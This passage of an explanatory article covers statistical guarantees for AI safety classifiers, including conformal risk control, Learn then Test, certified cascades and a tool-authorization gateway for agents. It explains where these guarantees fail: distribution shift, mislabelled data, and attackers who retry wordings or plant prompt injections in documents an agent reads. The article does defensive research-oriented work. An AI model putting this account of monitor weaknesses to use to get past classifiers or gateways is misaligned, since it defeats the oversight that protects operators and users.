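| 0.60 | 4 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 20,000 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 50,000 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the miss rate is exactly 5%, but the adjustment raises it above the target, so the developer has to use 0.75, which produces 1,000 more false flags a day. The method puts no limit on false flags.

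The imaginary request stands for the next dangerous request, whose outcome nobody knows yet. The proof assumes that this request is exchangeable with the 200 others, meaning that any of the 201 was equally likely to come last. The next request's expected loss is then no higher than the average over all 201, where the adjustment already assigns the unknown request the highest possible loss. The proof also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold falls, which is true of misses.

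### On average or with high probability

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this guarantee averages over the calibration data (the held-out requests) as well as the next request. The developer has only one calibration sample, which by chance may make the classifier look better than it is. If the developer could set the threshold anywhere instead of at one of five values, the true miss rate would exceed 5% for about 45% of possible calibration samples, and 7% for about 10% of them.

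Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments show this spread. With a target error rate of 10% on medical images, the actual rate averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have overshot the target.

An operator who will run one threshold for months would probably prefer a guarantee about that threshold. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) guarantees that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the true error rate at the selected setting is within the target.

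The method presumes that every candidate threshold misses more than 5% of dangerous requests and keeps only those for which the data make this implausible. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing so few misses would be 45% at a threshold of 0.75, 2.6% at 0.60 and 0.2% at 0.50. Testing five thresholds creates five chances for an unsafe one to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the permitted 5% chance of error by five, so a threshold passes only if its figure is below 1%. Only 0.50 passes, and it causes 50,000 false flags a day.

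A less wasteful version tests the thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, from the lowest up, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5%. Thresholds 0.50 and 0.60 pass and 0.75 fails, so the developer can use 0.60, with 20,000 false flags a day. In this example, moving from a guarantee about the average to one about the chosen threshold adds 14,000 false flags a day.

Learn then Test can also enforce several limits at once, such as limits on misses and false flags. If no threshold meets them all, it returns nothing, and the developer knows that the classifier isn't good enough or the sample is too small.

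### Results on safety classifiers

Many hosted language models don't provide the probabilities behind their answers. A developer who instructs one to answer "block" or "allow" therefore gets no score and has no threshold to adjust. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's instructions instead. Their first method generates 20 versions of the instructions and computes a Clopper-Pearson bound for each on held-out attacks, with a Bonferroni correction. Among the versions that pass, it selects the one that allows the largest number of harmless inputs. Their second method keeps rewriting the instructions in response to the results, but it has access to the held-out attacks only through a restricted interface, to keep it from tailoring the instructions to them.

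The researchers tested two models on two collections of prompt injections, which are attacks that hide instructions in the text a model reads. They set limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on the share of attacks missed, with 90% confidence. The first method could not certify any version in four of the 12 cases, while the second certified one in every case. All the certified versions stayed within their limits on new test data.

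These targets are much looser than most operators would want, but the strictest still caused many false positives. With GPT-4o mini on one collection, the second method let through 86% of harmless inputs at the 30% target but only 58% at the 10% target. The resulting 42% false positive rate would make the method unusable on general traffic.

False positive rates are easier to guarantee because harmless examples are plentiful. *ConformalGuard* (2026) compares ways of setting a threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. Conformal calibration stayed within the target, while the usual calibration methods were off by about 1.2 percentage points on average. In the running example, an error of that size would affect about 120,000 requests a day. To guarantee the running example's rate of 0.05% with conformal calibration, the developer would need at least 1,999 harmless examples, a tiny fraction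 of a day's traffic.

### Certified cascades

Errors can arise at several stages of a cascade. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) certifies each stage separately and adds up the results. Its cascade runs up to three language models on a question, in order of cost, and stops at the first one confident enough to answer.

The guarantee limits the chance that a random question gets a wrong answer from a confident model. Each stage gets part of the total error budget, and its errors are counted as a share of all questions, including those it didn't answer. For example, a stage that accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong has an error share of 2%, although 20% of its answers are wrong. Only one stage can answer each question, so the shares add up to the total. The sum is valid even if the stages tend to make the same mistakes,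 whereas such correlations can make other estimates of a cascade's error rate very inaccurate.

Each stage then has to pass the conformal test on its own held-out data. If any stage fails, the operator uses a backup policy chosen in advance instead of deploying the cascade. The guarantee counts the backup policy's errors as zero, however many there are, so it holds for the whole procedure partly by definition. The operator still has to measure the backup's errors.

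With a budget of 45%, every stage passed on three standard tests of knowledge, arithmetic and common sense:

| Test | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy | Smallest budget that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 16.7% | 83.3% | 35% |
| GSM8K | 23.7% | 75.3% | 30% |
| HellaSwag | 35.0% | 65.0% | 40% |

Compared with certifying the cascade as a whole, the method improved accuracy by 0.7 to 2 percentage points, and on HellaSwag it cut costs by 30%. But the middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper than the certified cascade on all three tests. Certification also failed by narrow margins. On GSM8K with a budget of 25%, the stages' adjusted errors totaled only 18.2%, but the cascade failed because the third stage's 3.12% exceeded its allowance of 3.07%.

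Sun and colleagues did not test safety classifiers, but the same addition would work for them, because each dangerous request that a cascade misses is missed at one particular stage. In the two-stage example with 95% recall, stage one clears about 1% of dangerous requests and stage two about 4%. With 200 held-out requests for each stage, that would mean two misses at stage one and eight at stage two. The adjusted rates are 1.49% and 4.48%, so budgets of 1.5% and 4.5% would just pass, for a total of 6%. If certification failed, the backup would have to be something like blocking every flagged request at stage one, since a backup that let dangerous requests through would make the guarantee worthless.

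### How the assumptions fail for rare, severe misuse

All of these methods assume that the calibration data resemble future requests. A developer can hardly collect such data for dangerous requests. If it takes its 200 examples from requests the classifier flagged, it will measure a miss rate of zero. Searching unflagged traffic for the five daily misses is hopeless, so the developer has to write examples or get them from red-teamers, and the guarantee then covers only requests like those. *Conf-Guard* (2026), which presents a detector for jailbreaks spread over several messages, reports that the guarantee held in most but not all cases when attack strategies were missing from the calibration data.

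Wrong labels can push the threshold too low or leave dangerous requests outside the guarantee. Suppose at most nine misses are allowed among 200 "dangerous" examples, but 10 of the examples are really harmless and score lower than all the others. The threshold must then be low enough to flag all 190 truly dangerous examples and at least one harmless one, and it might also flag millions of ordinary requests a day. If labellers overlook well-disguised dangerous requests, those requests never enter the calibration set, and the guarantee doesn't cover them, with no sign that they are missing.

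A correct label also has to describe the harm that the classifier is meant to prevent. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found in a manual audit that the labels in two widely used collections of harmful prompts, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, did not reliably track harm that someone could act on. It therefore interprets its detection rates as the share of attack prompts detected, a weaker claim than preventing harmful answers.

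The third difficulty is the number of examples needed. The adjusted miss rate can't fall below $1/(n+1)$, so a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 dangerous examples even if the classifier catches them all, and 95% confidence requires about 3,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would still have a 73% chance of producing no harmful output on the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT. The largest collection the paper reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and a perfect result on those would not rule out a harm rate of 0.14%.

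Averages also hide the worst cases. Suppose two of the 100 dangerous requests a day concern an especially lethal pathogen. A classifier could miss both every day and use only two percentage points of a 5% limit. The developer could give such a miss a loss of 1,000 instead of 1, but $B$ in the formula then becomes 1,000 too. With 200 examples, the adjustment alone adds about 5 to the average loss. To get the adjustment below 1, the developer would need at least 1,000 examples, and many of them would have to involve the pathogen for the estimate to be useful.

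### What reweighting can repair

If traffic changes in a known way, the developer can sometimes repair the guarantee by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. Suppose 100 of the 200 examples concern biology and 100 cybersecurity, and at a threshold of 0.75 the classifier misses two of the first kind and seven of the second. If cybersecurity's share of dangerous requests rises from half to 90%, its examples get a weight of 1.8 and the biology examples a weight of 0.2. For a new cybersecurity request, the adjusted miss rate becomes

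$$\frac{0.2\times 2 + 1.8\times 7 + 1.8}{200 + 1.8} \approx 7.3\%$$

That is above the 5% target, so the developer has to lower the threshold. Reweighting works if the mix of requests is all that has changed, the calibration set includes every kind of request that now arrives, and the developer knows the right weights. It can't help with a new kind of attack, because the calibration set has no examples of it to reweight.

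In practice, a developer has to estimate the weights, usually by training a model to tell old traffic from new. Leong (2026) tried this with four classifiers in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. For three of them, the model separated the two kinds of traffic perfectly and every calibration example got the minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect, without any warning. For one kind of change, compressing the data first raised the share of cases in which the method's set of possible labels included the right one, by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another. However, the result no longer carries a guarantee.

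Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for changes of any kind, but it loosens quickly because it adds up a measure of how far each calibration example's distribution differs from the new request's. If each of 200 examples differs by 0.1 percentage points, a guaranteed limit of 5% rises to 25%.

The operator may not notice that the guarantee no longer holds. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) shows that if a new source of attacks produces the same distribution of scores as a known source, no detector that relies only on those scores can tell them apart, however long it runs.

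### Users who choose their inputs after seeing the system

An attacker who tries wordings until one gets through breaks the assumption behind the proofs. The calibration requests came from people who didn't know which wordings the finished classifier would miss. The attacker chooses a request because the classifier misses it, so it is no longer equally likely to have been any of the 201. The guaranteed miss rate therefore doesn't apply to the attacker's requests. Reweighting doesn't help, because the weights would have to account in advance for a choice that depends on the threshold they are used to set.

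A developer can extend the guarantee to tricks it lists in advance. It could rewrite each of the 200 requests in 30 known ways and count a request as missed if the classifier misses any version. The guarantee from conformal risk control then holds even if users pick the worst of those 30 versions, but not if they invent a new trick.

Jawad and colleagues tested attackers who got up to 100 tries per attack. With instructions from an ordinary optimiser, the share of successful attacks rose from about 33% to 80%. With the instructions certified for a 10% target, it stayed at or below 7%. This is encouraging, but the researchers present the test as a robustness check, and their guarantee doesn't cover it. The best evidence of robustness against attackers who adapt is still how much effort skilled people need to get through.

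### Limiting the damage instead of the error rate

An operator can also accept that the classifier will sometimes be wrong and limit the effects of its errors. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, design a system that does this for AI agents that use tools to do things such as read, export or delete records. Organisations often give an agent broad standing permissions because the agent needs them for some tasks. An agent asked only to summarise last week's records has no reason to export the whole database, but its permissions would let it.

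In this design, a classifier reads the user's request and issues a short-lived certificate listing the kinds of action the request justifies, the records they may touch and their limits. A gateway outside the model hides the tools that the certificate doesn't cover and checks the details of every action the agent proposes. If a document contains an instruction to export everything, the gateway blocks the export, because only the user's own message can justify an action.

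The main proposition is that the gateway never accepts an action that the standing permissions forbid. This follows because an action needs approval from both the standing permissions and the certificate, so a wrong certificate can remove permissions but can't add any. The guarantee holds no matter how bad the classifier is or who has manipulated it, provided that every action passes through the gateway.

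The gateway fails closed when the classifier has low confidence, the action is risky, or the gateway can't determine the limits of the action's effects. Instead of letting the agent act immediately, the gateway refuses, asks the user to clarify, or prepares a draft for a person to approve, depending on the case.

Unlike the first guarantee, the second, that executed actions stay within what the user asked for, depends on the classifier. It holds only if the certificate is no broader than the request and the system correctly estimates what each action will do. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, using three open-weight models, the agents completed no unsafe action, but the gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts. In 24 of these, an attack had inflated an amount and the certificate set either no limit or too weak a limit. The other 16 came from deceptive tools. It is hard to credit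 the certificates with preventing unsafe actions in these trials, because Zhu and Wang didn't run the same trials without them, and in a scripted test the existing controls alone prevented every unsafe action.

The agents completed none of the 108 harmless tasks without human review, and 36 ended as drafts. Most of the others failed because the models sent invalid commands, so the gateway's rules weren't the only cause. When the researchers rescored the trials under stricter limits, unsafe drafts fell from 40 to zero, but useful drafts also fell, from 36 to 15. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to find out why her program crashes. The certificate would allow the agent to read the code, but the gateway would refuse the one-line fix because she never asked for a change.

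Several dangers remain:

- The gateway can't stop harm that the standing permissions allow and the certificate wrongly covers. If the permissions are too broad, so is the limit on the damage.
- A user who asks for something harmful may get it if the standing permissions allow it.
- A tool may do something other than what its description says.
- Attackers can flood reviewers with drafts until someone approves a bad one.

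An AI service that answers questions could apply the same principle by giving ordinary accounts only the capabilities it would be willing to give anyone, and widening access after an identity check. The five misses a day in the running example could then expose only what an ordinary account can already get. But if ordinary accounts use the most capable model and only the classifier blocks dangerous answers, the accounts' standing permissions already include those answers, and the proposition guarantees nothing useful. Narrower permissions make the guarantee useful, but they also restrict everyone who hasn't passed the check.

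### Claims and the evidence they need

| What an operator might claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| "The classifier caught 190 of our 200 test cases." | The test cases, their source and who labelled them. This says nothing yet about other requests. |
| "With 95% confidence, it misses at most 8.3% of requests like these." | A random sample with checked labels, a classifier and threshold fixed before the test, and a Clopper-Pearson bound |
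| "Our way of choosing thresholds keeps misses below 5% on average." | Conformal risk control on held-out requests that are exchangeable with future ones |
| "With 95% confidence, the threshold we use misses at most 5%." | Learn then Test, with every threshold tried and the correction for trying several |
| "The whole cascade stays within its error budget." | Separate held-out data for each stage, errors counted as a share of all relevant requests, and the error rate of the backup policy |
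| "The guarantee still holds although our traffic has changed." | Proof that the old data include every kind of new request, reliable weights, and preferably fresh labels |
| "It almost never misses the most dangerous requests." | Thousands of examples of that kind of request, with a separate bound for them |
| "Attackers can't get past it." | No statistical bound can establish this. Red-team results can support a weaker claim about the time, skill and money an attacker needs. |
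| "A wrong verdict can't give anyone extra permissions." | A design in which the classifier can only narrow permissions, tests that nothing bypasses the gateway, and a review of the standing permissions |
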